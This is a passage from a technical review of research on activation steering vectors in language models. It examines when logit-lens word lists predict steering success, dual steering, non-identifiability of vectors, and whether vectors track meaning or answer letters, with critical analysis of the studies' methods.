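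The criticism also weakens the steering test. At the last layer, steering changes the gap between "King" and "king" by the dot product of the steering direction and the difference between the two words' output vectors. This dot product is the causal inner product of the two concepts, so a result near zero repeats the finding about right angles. The left-out word pairs and the Wikipedia test are better evidence, but they support the existence of reading directions more than the choice of inner product.

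The post also notes that the definition covers only concepts that differ by single tokens. It isn't clear which pairs of words would define truthfulness or sycophancy, and the same seems true of refusal.

There is also a case for the ordinary dot product. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows, in a simplified model of language, that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost at right angles under it. The training process could therefore single out the dot product even though the training objective may not. This would help explain why cosines between directions are often meaningful in practice.

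No inner product can separate every concept, though, because a space with n dimensions has room for at most n directions at right angles. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that some interference is unavoidable once a model represents more than n independent concepts. They treat any difference between two activations as a sum of overlapping concept directions, so the same steering vector can work on one input and fail on another, depending on which other concepts it also affects.

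### Adding a probe without disturbing other words

Park, Nief and colleagues take the distinction between reading and steering further in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Many researchers train a probe β and then add it to the activation. This moves the activation the shortest straight-line distance needed to reach a chosen probe value. But a short move can still change the output probabilities a lot, including those of words unrelated to the concept. When the paper's experiment steered from "maintain" to "maintains", for example, the probability of "to" also rose.

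Their alternative, dual steering, starts from the average output vector, with each token weighted by its current probability. It changes the activation so that this average moves in the direction β. For a small step of size ε, the change to the activation is

Δh = ε Cov_p⁻¹ β

where Cov_p is the covariance of the output vectors weighted by those probabilities. This is the same formula as the causal inner product, except that likely tokens now count for more. If the four tokens in the earlier example are equally likely, it gives the same direction, (2, −4).

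In real text, a few tokens usually have almost all the probability. The weighted covariance then reflects only the differences among those tokens, and may have no inverse. Park, Nief and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal and take many small steps, recomputing the covariance at each step.

They prove that, among all activations that give the probe a chosen reading, dual steering reaches one that changes the output probabilities as little as possible. If the concept only moves probability within pairs such as "father" and "mother", dual steering also disturbs everything else as little as possible. The proof assumes that the probe captures the concept and nothing else, which they acknowledge is a strict requirement.

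They tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, with changes such as English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to text. Dual steering and simple addition both made the target concept more likely. Dual steering did better on three measures of side effects: the total probability of the relevant word pairs, the change in the probabilities of everything else, and the change in their ranking. When they steered "a photo of one cat" towards dogs in MetaCLIP-2, simple addition at first made a picture of a cat and a dog together the top match. Dual steering moved probability from cat pictures to the corresponding dog pictures.

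These tests are stricter than the earlier ones on LLaMA-2, which compared the logits of a few words. The gap between the logits of "King" and "king" can stay constant while both words lose most of their probability to a third word.

Simple addition did much better when the vector was a difference between average activations. For several concepts, it then kept the total probability of the word pairs roughly constant, although the ranking of unrelated words could still shift. This fits the idea that such a vector is already a steering direction. Dual steering is therefore more useful for a probe than for an ordinary steering vector.

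Both theories describe the vector that enters the unembedding, and both papers leave earlier layers to future work. A small step d at a middle layer changes the last layer's output by roughly Jd, where J is the Jacobian of the later layers. Ignoring the final normalisation, the matrix to invert would be Jᵀ Cov_p J, which depends on the later layers as well as on W_U. Neither theory justifies multiplying a middle-layer probe by the inverse covariance of the output vectors, because this leaves out J.

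## Does a readable word list predict whether a steering vector works?

A readable word list is a useful check on a steering vector only if vectors with readable lists steer better. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree on whether they do. Billa found that steering works where the logit lens already shows the right answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports vectors that steer with over 90% accuracy although their word lists are gibberish.

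### The evidence that readable concepts are steerable

Billa starts from the model's activations on prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". The measure, A_lin, is the accuracy of the logit lens at a given layer:

A_lin = share of prompts for which the top logit-lens token is the right answer

Guessing would score almost zero, because Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. To test steering, Billa picks one answer and computes a difference-in-means vector between the prompts with that answer and the other prompts. Billa then adds this vector while the model processes the other prompts and records how much the probability of the chosen answer rises.

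The main test used 24 pairs of contrasting answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid", with matched prompts. For each pair, Billa compared the highest A_lin at any layer with the largest rise in probability at any layer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continent pair had a peak A_lin of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the chosen continent by 0.77.

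A_lin also helps to choose which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector meant to replace "London" with "Paris" did nothing at the middle layer, where A_lin was zero. At layer 22 of 26, it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Billa argues that a steering vector works through its direct effect, so its projection has to give the wanted token a high score. A_lin is high when the model represents the concept in directions that W_U converts into token scores. In three models, the higher the wanted token scored in the vector's projection, the more its probability tended to rise (correlations of 0.73 to 0.84). This is the closest the study comes to testing word lists, since A_lin is computed from activations.

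Information that W_U doesn't decode seems of little use for this kind of steering. A trained linear classifier could tell the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at early layers had no effect. Billa therefore adds a second measure, the lens's accuracy after a small trained neural network corrects the activation, and distinguishes three regimes.

| Logit lens | Lens with trained network | Billa's prediction |
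|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model hasn't represented the concept yet, so no method can steer it |
| Low | High | Difference-in-means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | Difference-in-means works |

### How far that evidence goes

The correlation depends on comparing similar tasks. Billa found a correlation of only 0.18, which wasn't statistically significant, across tasks that differed in their number of possible answers and style of prompt. A_lin is therefore little help in predicting which of two vectors will work better if they have very different purposes.

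Depth also explains part of the correlation between A_lin and the effect of steering. Both rise towards the end of the model, and any two quantities that do this will correlate across layers. Across five tasks in Gemma-2-2B, controlling for layer reduced the pooled correlation from 0.78 to 0.51. Within individual tasks, the correlation remained significant in four of the five.

Many of the 24 pairs also have an A_lin near zero and hardly respond to steering. These pairs raise the correlation but don't show that A_lin can rank the concepts that do respond. The table gives the correlation with and without them, and the number of pairs in brackets.

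| Model | All pairs | Pairs with a peak A_lin above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

In the first two models, A_lin is much better at identifying hopeless cases than at ranking the rest.

Both quantities may also depend on whether the model knows the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, A_lin was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly, and at most 0.17 on those it got wrong. Gemma's A_lin also predicted steering in Qwen2.5-7B with a correlation of 0.85, almost as well as Qwen's own A_lin did. This suggests that much of the correlation comes from how easy the concepts are for language models in general, rather than from the geometry of a particular model.

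Even a perfect word list doesn't guarantee a strong steering effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the wanted token ranked first in the projections of the day–night and singular–plural vectors, but steering raised its probability by only 0.06 and 0.05. For the continent vector, the wanted token ranked third, and steering raised its probability by 0.20.

### The evidence that unreadable vectors steer well

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf studied function vectors for 12 tasks:

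- giving an antonym, a synonym or the category a word belongs to
- giving a country's capital, a Spanish translation or an object's colour
- forming a past tense or a plural
- capitalising a word, giving its first letter or spelling it backwards
- reversing the sentiment of a phrase.

The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight phrasings, with a separate vector for each. Each vector was the mean last-token activation on prompts with five worked examples minus the mean on the same questions without them. Nadaf added the vector to prompts without examples, tried every layer and at least eight strengths, and kept the best result.

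Averaged over the phrasings, accuracy was 82% to 98% for past tenses and 85% to 100% for plurals, depending on the model. But the vectors' word lists contained fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". Across all the tasks, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. The first-letter task was a partial exception, because about 82% of the top tokens in the base Llama were single characters, though not the right ones for a given word.

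Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the models' unsteered activations on the same kind of prompt. Nadaf counted the lens as successful if the right token was among its top ten on more than 10% of prompts at the best layer, and steering as successful if its accuracy was above 10%. The 12 tasks and six models gave 72 cases.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
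| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Steering often produced answers that the lens didn't show, the opposite of what Nadaf had expected. One of the largest gaps was for capitals in the base Llama, where steering reached 88% with the best phrasing and the lens reached only 5.6%.

Nadaf concludes that a function vector holds an instruction, such as "give the capital", which later layers carry out. Consistent with this, steering in the paper's highlighted examples worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the lens showed answers only around layers 28 to 32. Averaged over all tasks, the best steering layer was later, at about layer 11 of 32 in Llama and 21 of 42 in Gemma, but still well before the answers became readable.

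### What the two-by-two table leaves open

The lens in that table was applied to activations from prompts that the model often couldn't answer. Without examples or steering, the base Llama gave the right capital 8% of the time, compared with 84% with five examples, so there were few right answers for the lens to find. Its low score shows that the vector made the model do something new, but not that it acts through directions that can't be read through W_U.

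Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vector, which is a fairer test. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the lens's accuracy on object colours rose from 1% to 92%. For capitals in the base Llama, it did not exceed 8% at any later layer. Nadaf infers that vectors in Mistral write the answer into the residual stream, whereas those in Llama and Gemma change how later layers process it.

The Llama result is hard to take at face value because, at the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual scores for the next token. If steering usually made the capital the next token, the lens would show it there. The mismatch probably arises because steering and the lens are scored differently. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the first five tokens of output, but the lens succeeds only if one particular token is among the top ten for the next position. An answer that comes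 after a line break, or that begins with a different version of the token, counts for steering but not for the lens.

Differences between tokenizers could therefore produce some of the split between model families. The split also has exceptions. Steering hardly made capitals more readable in the instruction-tuned Mistral. In the base Llama, the gain in readability correlated with steering accuracy across tasks at 0.84, so some of Llama's vectors seem to make answers readable.

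Scoring matters most for first letters, because a short output can easily contain the right letter by chance. First letters account for three of the ten cases where only steering succeeds.

The counts also depend on how successful steering is defined, and the paper is inconsistent about this. It defines success by average accuracy over the eight phrasings, but the table matches its figures for the best phrasing. Using the average gives nine cases in which only steering succeeds and eight in which only the lens does, so the imbalance of ten to three mostly disappears, though three of those eight are sentiment reversal, which has a looser lens test, and four are spelling backwards, where the lens barely passes.

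### Can a better decoder find the missing answers?

Nadaf made two further attempts to find answers in the unsteered activations. One used a restricted tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each coordinate separately before applying the unembedding. It closed only one of 14 gaps. (The paper doesn't explain why it counts 14 here and 10 in the table.) The lens's limits make this failure weaker evidence, not especially strong evidence as Nadaf argues, because the lens can't correct for a rotation of the coordinates, which is one of the main reasons a logit lens might fail.

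The other attempt used a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the activation. Nadaf tested it on questions left out of its training and compared it with an identical network trained on shuffled answers. To succeed, the network had to put the right answer in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the shuffled version by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on five of the ten gaps. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it had the right answer in its top ten 91% of the time, against 35% for the shuffled version and 8% for the logit lens.

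The other five gaps aren't good evidence that the answers are absent. Three are for object colours, which have so few possible answers that the shuffled network scored 88% or more, leaving the trained network little room to score higher. The trained network can also miss answers that are present. For capitals in the base Gemma, it scored 0% while the logit lens scored 93%, probably because its training answers didn't include the capitals of the test countries.

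None of these problems affects the gibberish lists of the past-tense and plural vectors, which steer very well.

### Promoting one answer and setting a task

Billa's vector has to promote the same answer on every prompt. A vector added after the last layer does roughly this, because it changes the logits by about the same amounts whatever the input. A function vector, however, has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so promoting the same word on every prompt would not work.

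A steering vector that promotes a whole group of words can sometimes work. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the model gives "a" a logit of 6, "Paris" 4 and "Tokyo" 2, and that the two cities' logits are swapped for Japan. A vector that adds 5 to every capital gives the right answer both times, with a logit of 9, because the right capital already has a higher logit than the wrong one. Antonyms are harder because the right answer could be almost any word, so there is no small group to promote.

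*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) directly tests how much of a vector's effect its word list captures. The paper makes each vector by summing the average outputs of a few attention heads that help the model do the task. It then builds new vectors that reproduce either the original's 100 most probable tokens or its probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. The table gives their percentage accuracy on prompts without examples.

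| Task | Top tokens of the original | Original | Matching the top 100 | Matching all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83 | 58 | 29 |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 71 | 6 | 52 |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48 | 5 | 40 |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47 | 23 | 27 |
| English to French | "masc", "embr" and other fragments | 45 | 5 | 42 |
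| Present to past | received, changed, killed | 20 | 4 | 7 |

On four of the six tasks, a vector with the same top words reproduces almost none of the original vector's effect. Capitals are the main exception, as one would expect if promoting a small group of words is enough for that task. Readability doesn't track accuracy here either. The past-tense vector has an ideal word list but the lowest accuracy, while the French vector has a meaningless list and does about as well as the antonym vector. Six tasks are too few to estimate a correlation, but the French vector shows that an unreadable vector can work.

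The same experiment complicates Nadaf's result, because most of these lists are readable and Nadaf's aren't. The difference probably comes from how the vectors were made. Selecting attention heads by their effect on the task leaves out much of the model's other activity, whereas Nadaf's difference in means also captures how the prompts differ in length and format.

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used a third method. They took the whole activation at a middle layer after a set of examples and substituted it for the activation on a new prompt without examples. This kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the examples give. In LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens for the capitals task included "capital", "cities" and "Paris", and those for translation from French included "English", among unrelated tokens such as "Mason". For a grammar task, the only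 relevant token was the fragment "partici". Because these tokens were read from activations, some may reflect what the model was about to predict.

### Where the vector goes in

Steering also worked best at very different depths in Billa's and Nadaf's experiments, which makes sense given what each vector contains. Billa's vector comes from prompts with different answers, and the answer becomes readable at the last token only in late layers. Nadaf's comes from prompts with and without examples, and the model has to work out the task from the examples before it can apply it. Adding a function vector early leaves later layers in which the model can apply the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that its vectors work well in early and middle layers and much less well in late ones. If they worked through their direct effect on the output, they should work at least as well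 in late layers.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors one layer at a time, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and compared the results across layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token most similar to the last layer's vector was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Steering with this vector mainly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". When they instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

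The word list worked so well for the last-layer vector because no later layers could alter its effect. The vector trained one layer earlier gave a larger gain, but when Sinii and colleagues made it bypass the final layer's computation, accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector. The extra gain therefore came from how the final layer processed the vector. Vectors at all the earlier layers shifted the model's final activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but these shifts had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the shift from the last-layer vector.

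Position in the text also matters, and may explain why Wang and colleagues got words for caution in several languages from their vector for safe choices but nonsense from their vector for Tokyo. Both vectors come from tests of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model learns a fact or preference from data that only imply it and then uses it in new situations. For example, a model trained on cautious choices could describe itself as cautious, and one trained on distances from "City 12345" could identify the city.

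For safe choices, the share of related words in the top ten fell across layers 20 to 29, roughly in line with the effect of fine-tuning at each layer. This supports Billa's view within one concept, although Wang and colleagues judged the words by hand and don't report a comparison with random vectors. The vectors for mathematical functions were as unreadable as the one for Tokyo.

Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, which worked as well as fine-tuning on all three kinds of task. For safe choices, they added the vector at the last token before the answer, where it can affect the output directly. For cities and functions, they added it only at the code name, earlier in the prompt. From there it can reach the answer only through attention, so it doesn't have to be readable through W_U. The best layer was 22 for safe choices, 15 for Tokyo and 2 for the function they examined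 most closely. Even for safe choices, the directly trained vectors had less readable word lists than those taken from fine-tuning.

### Predicting success without words

Billa's and Nadaf's measures both require a known answer that a single token can identify. Refusal has no such answer, since a model can decline in many ways. When Billa tested a refusal direction, the predictor was how well the direction separated activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones.

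Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested predictors of this kind on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety, in six models. The best one compares the length of the difference-in-means vector v with the spread within each set of activations:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (total variance in set A + total variance in set B)

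Steering was measured by how fast the logit of the wanted answer rose relative to that of the unwanted one as the steering strength increased. This measure's correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Pooled over the models, it was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio was high when the difference in means had recovered that direction accurately. A vector may therefore steer well because the data isolate the concept well, which could also make its word list more readable.

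The length of the difference isn't enough by itself to predict whether steering works. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares it with steering success for 50 behaviours and reports no meaningful relationship. This is compatible with Bhattarai and Alhanai's result, because a long difference may come from activations that vary a lot anyway. For example, doubling every activation doubles the difference but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The two studies also measure success differently. *What Can We Actually Steer?* scores how strongly generated text expresses a trait, while Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions.

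Agreement between individual pairs of prompts also helps predict whether a vector will work. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computes a separate difference vector for each pair and averages their cosine similarities at each layer. Layers with high agreement were more likely to steer well at a suitable strength. These measures require no judgement about words and work when no single token expresses the behaviour. But they don't show what the vector represents, since a vector that cleanly separates two topics would also score well.

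### What a readable or unreadable list is evidence for

If a steering vector has a readable word list, adding the vector near the end of the model, at the position where the model predicts the next token, should directly make the listed words more likely. Comparing the words' probabilities with and without the vector tests this. Putting one of the words in the prompt, as Sinii and colleagues did, tests whether that word accounts for the change in behaviour. The list doesn't show that the effect will be large. For a vector added earlier in the model, the list may show what the vector contains but not how it works.

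When the aim is to promote one known word from a late layer, an unreadable word list is evidence that the steering vector won't work. In Gemma-2-2B, the target word ranked 220,916th in the list for Billa's vector contrasting natural and artificial things, and steering had no measurable effect on that word's probability. An unreadable list is little reason to discard a vector if it is added at an early or middle layer, or if the right output depends on the input. Nadaf's vector for plurals had an incoherent list, but steering with it produced the right output nearly every time in Gemma.

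## Is there one correct direction to read, and what does it control?

A word list describes one vector. If quite different vectors can produce the same behaviour, each has its own list, and some of the words may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that different vectors can always produce the same behaviour, and that behaviour alone can never identify one correct direction.

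### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Their argument uses the linear approximation for weak steering. Let K be the matrix of rates at which each logit responds to each coordinate of the activation. (It combines J, the Jacobian of the later layers, with the final normalisation and W_U.) Adding αv to the activation changes the logits by about αKv. Now suppose that some vector n has no effect on any logit, so that Kn = 0. Then

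K(v + n) = Kv + Kn = Kv

and v + n steers just as v does. The vectors with Kn = 0 make up the null space of K. Any multiple of n is also in the null space, so if one such vector exists, infinitely many vectors share v's effect. Testing more prompts doesn't help if n has no effect on any of them.

Vectors with the same effect can point in very different directions. If the later layers erase the second of two coordinates, then (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same effect although they are at right angles. So do (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose cosine similarity is −0.6.

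The null-space component also changes the word list if we read the vector before the later layers erase that component. An example is the same two-dimensional model with v = (2, 0) and n = (0, 3).

| Token | Vector in W_U | Word-list score of v | Word-list score of v + n | Actual change in the logit, for either vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| piano | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
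| reckless | (−1, 0) | −2 | −2 | −2 |

"Piano" tops the list for v + n, but neither v nor v + n changes its logit. Multiplying by J before W_U would give both vectors the same list. The problem mostly disappears at the last layer, because no later layer can erase n and nearly every direction changes some logit through W_U. The main exception is the part that the final normalisation cancels.

Real steering vectors could easily contain such components, since a difference in means includes differences that later layers don't use. But the proof doesn't fully support its conclusion. K changes from prompt to prompt, so n has to lie in its null space for every prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that a shared null space exists. They also rely on K having a low effective rank, which makes the effect of many directions small, not zero. A long enough component along one of those directions would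 still change the output.

### What the experiments show

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts and steered with it on 100 new prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to v and steered again with the sum. Classifiers scored the trait in both sets of outputs. The difference between the average scores, divided by the scores' standard deviation, averaged between 0.06 and 0.19 over ten random vectors. By convention, an effect size below 0.2 is negligible.

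This is a mild test because the random vector had length one, while v was not normalized. If v had length 5, adding the random vector would turn it by only 11 degrees and lengthen it by 2%.

Weak steering would also give this result. If v hardly changed a trait, outputs steered with v and with v + n would both score about the same as unsteered outputs, and so about the same as each other. Ruling this out requires the effect size of v relative to no steering, but the tables of trait scores only compare steered outputs with one another.

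The same doubt applies to their most striking result. For sentiment in Llama, they compared the difference in means with the main direction of variation in the activations. The two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the effect size between them was only 0.19. This is possible if most of each vector does nothing, as with (1, 2) and (1, −2) when only the first coordinate has an effect. But the sign of a main direction of variation is arbitrary, so the calculation could equally have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. It seems more likely that neither vector changed sentiment much.

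The added vector did make a difference in some conditions. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the test on several kinds of prompt, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to variable classifier scores, but more variable scores should usually make an effect size smaller, because it is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation.

A further test gave the added orthogonal vector the same length as v and measured the next-token logits directly. Adding this vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as v had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

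Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from a different comparison. Adding the orthogonal vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But we should expect this even if every direction affects the logits, because replacing v both removes its effect and adds a new one. If v moves the logits by b, a random vector moves them by r, and the two movements are unrelated, the replacement moves them by √(b² + r²). If adding the orthogonal vector also moves them by r, the expected ratio is r / √(b² + r²), or 0.71 when b and r are equal.

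| Model and trait | Change from v (b) | Further change from orthogonal vector (r) | Reported ratio | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The formula comes within 0.1 of the reported ratio in all ten cases, so the ratios are no evidence of a null space.

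Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space's size has a similar flaw. They count 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 directions as active because activations vary along them across 200 prompts, but they acknowledge that they haven't checked whether these are the directions that affect the output. Any 200 activations vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would class at least 95% of Llama's directions as inert even if all of them affected the output.

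A weaker version of their claim is still plausible, because a trait score is a single number and many vectors can produce the same score while changing the text in different ways. But directions aren't freely interchangeable. Sinii and colleagues trained three steering vectors for mathematics, each at right angles to the others, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. Earlier work had suggested that such vectors would work equally well.

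### Different prompts give different vectors

Changing the training prompts also produces different vectors for the same behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets that each covered one behaviour or attitude. The types differed in whether the prompt ended with an answer, included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or included five worked examples. Vectors from different types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet vectors from every type shifted the logits towards the wanted answer on average, and no type was clearly the best.

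Some of the variation comes from the token position at which the researchers record activations. If the prompt already contains the answer, they record at the answer token, where the model predicts what comes next. Otherwise they record one token earlier, where the model predicts the answer.

Vectors from these two positions may work partly because they share a component. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tests this by finding the main direction of difference just before the model starts to respond and removing it from vectors built from answers. In Gemma-2-9B, removing it lowered the average steering score from 0.281 to 0.208, so the shared direction matters, but about three quarters of the score remained without it.

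Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that its seven types of steering vector tend to succeed on the same datasets, with many correlations above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations are much more mixed, and some are negative. Two vectors can therefore have similar average effects but change the answers to different questions, so Braun's vectors aren't equivalent in Venkatesh and Kurapath's sense.

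The averages also don't show how often steering failed. It moved the logits away from the wanted answer on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

Braun and colleagues found that two properties of the training data predict larger steering effects and fewer questions that move the wrong way. The first is agreement among the training pairs' activation differences, which also predicted which layers steer well in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* The second is separation between the positive and negative activations along the steering vector.

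Agreement is less useful for choosing between types of prompt. The thesis shows that instructions and worked examples make the differences agree much more. With some of these prompts, ten pairs usually give a vector whose cosine with the full-data vector is above 0.95. But these vectors don't steer clearly better, probably because every pair contains the same instruction, so some of the agreement comes from the instruction's own effect.

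More data doesn't produce a single correct vector either. With 200 to 500 training pairs, vectors from different samples of the same prompt type have cosines above 0.99 with each other, but different prompt types converge on different directions. A word list that is stable across samples may therefore still change with the prompt format. It helps to build a separate vector from each of two prompt types and give more weight to words that appear on both lists.

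Results from one model may not carry over to others. Da Silva and colleagues tested three steering methods, including function vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. One method, DoLa, favours tokens whose logit-lens probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. On a truthfulness test, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, made no difference in Llama 3 8B, and lowered accuracy from 44% to 39% in Qwen2 72B. In the models they examined, correct and incorrect answers started to become more likely at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

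### Does the vector follow the meaning or the letter?

A vector can raise the score a researcher measures without controlling the intended concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing which letter stood for which answer. Its main dataset, NormBank, asks whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected for the chef.

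The prompts used to build the vectors labelled taboo situations A, normal ones B and expected ones C. Each vector was the difference in means between situations with different labels, taken at the last token before the answer. The researchers then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected, a vector for the concept "expected" should favour A, while a vector for the letter C should still favour C.

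The table gives the change in the log-probability of the target answer relative to the contrasting answer, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Change towards the original letter | Change towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
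| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors seem to control social judgement very well with the original letters, but when the letters are reassigned, the vectors mostly steer toward the same letter regardless of its new meaning. Where all three letters changed meaning, the vectors even steered slightly away from the intended meaning.

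A vector that favoured C, the third letter, also tended to favour Z among X, Y and Z, and 3 among 1, 2 and 3, even when the options appeared in a different order. The paper therefore describes the vectors as following an index, or place in a sequence. But the effect was much weaker with the new labels. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 4.7 with A, B and C to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with numbers, so much of it was tied to the particular letters. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception because its vectors, averaged over all these variations, followed meaning more than index.

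The letter effect arises late. With vectors of equal length, meaning had a slightly larger effect than the letter halfway through the models, but the letter had the larger effect three quarters of the way through. When Gao and colleagues took the vector from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared in the prompt, the letter effect fell by 98%.

They also identified which part of the vector was responsible. For pairs of letters, they calculated which small change to the activation would most increase one letter's logit relative to the other's. They kept the two to sixteen main directions of these changes, depending on the model, and split the steering vector into a component along these directions and a remainder.

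| Part of the vector | Share of squared length | Share of letter effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Along the directions that affect the letters | 15.4% | 96.3% |
| Remainder | 84.6% | 1.0% |

This supports Venkatesh and Kurapath's basic idea better than their own tests do, since most of a working steering vector had almost no effect on which letter the model picked. The larger part may still affect other outputs, but a word list from the whole vector would mix words from that part with words from the smaller part that did affect the choice.

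On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset in which models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the vectors followed meaning more than the letter under all five reassignments. Depth may be part of the reason, because for three of the four models these vectors came from about halfway through the model, where vectors had also followed meaning slightly more on NormBank. On a third dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors followed the letter more overall, again with Qwen as the exception.

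Multiple-choice scores can also be a poor guide to what a model writes. Gao and colleagues applied published steering vectors for hallucination, sycophancy and refusal to two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models scored the written answers from 0 to 10, and their scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180.

| Behaviour | Multiple-choice score | Change in written answers |
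|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | rose | +1.60 |
| Sycophancy | fell | +1.11 |
| Refusal | rose a lot | −0.13 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.18) |

The refusal vector made the models favour the option that expressed refusal, but it didn't make them refuse more often in their own words.

### Removing chosen words from a vector

A similar method can test whether a vector works simply by making certain words more likely. We remove everything in the vector that the unembedding would read as those words, then measure how much steering remains. For one word with output vector w, the calculation is

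v_rest = v − ((v · w) / (w · w)) w

Here w should include the final normalisation's gains. The new vector is at right angles to w, so to a first approximation it has no direct effect on the word's logit. For several words, we remove the part of v that lies in the space their output vectors span. We can't do this for the whole vocabulary, because when there are more tokens than dimensions, the output vectors normally span the entire space and nothing of v would be left.

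The top word for the steering vector (3, 1, 1) in the first worked example was "careful". Removing the part along "careful" leaves (0.2, 1, −0.4).

| Token | Vector in W_U | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | (2, 0, 1) | 7 | 0 |
| piano | (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 2.2 |
| the | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | −1.2 |
| reckless | (−2, 0, 1) | −5 | −0.8 |

Removing "careful" from the steering vector also removes most of its direct effect on "reckless", because the two words' output vectors overlap. The remaining vector is only a third as long, so it might steer poorly because it is short. A fair test would therefore also involve rescaling it to the original length, and comparing the results with those from removing unrelated words.

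If steering survives, the vector must work through later layers or through words outside the chosen set. If steering disappears at a middle layer, the result is harder to interpret, because later layers may also have used the removed part. *Liar, Liar* (Gupta, 2026) sets out the mathematics of such a test for vectors meant to reduce deception, but leaves the experiments to a separate plan.

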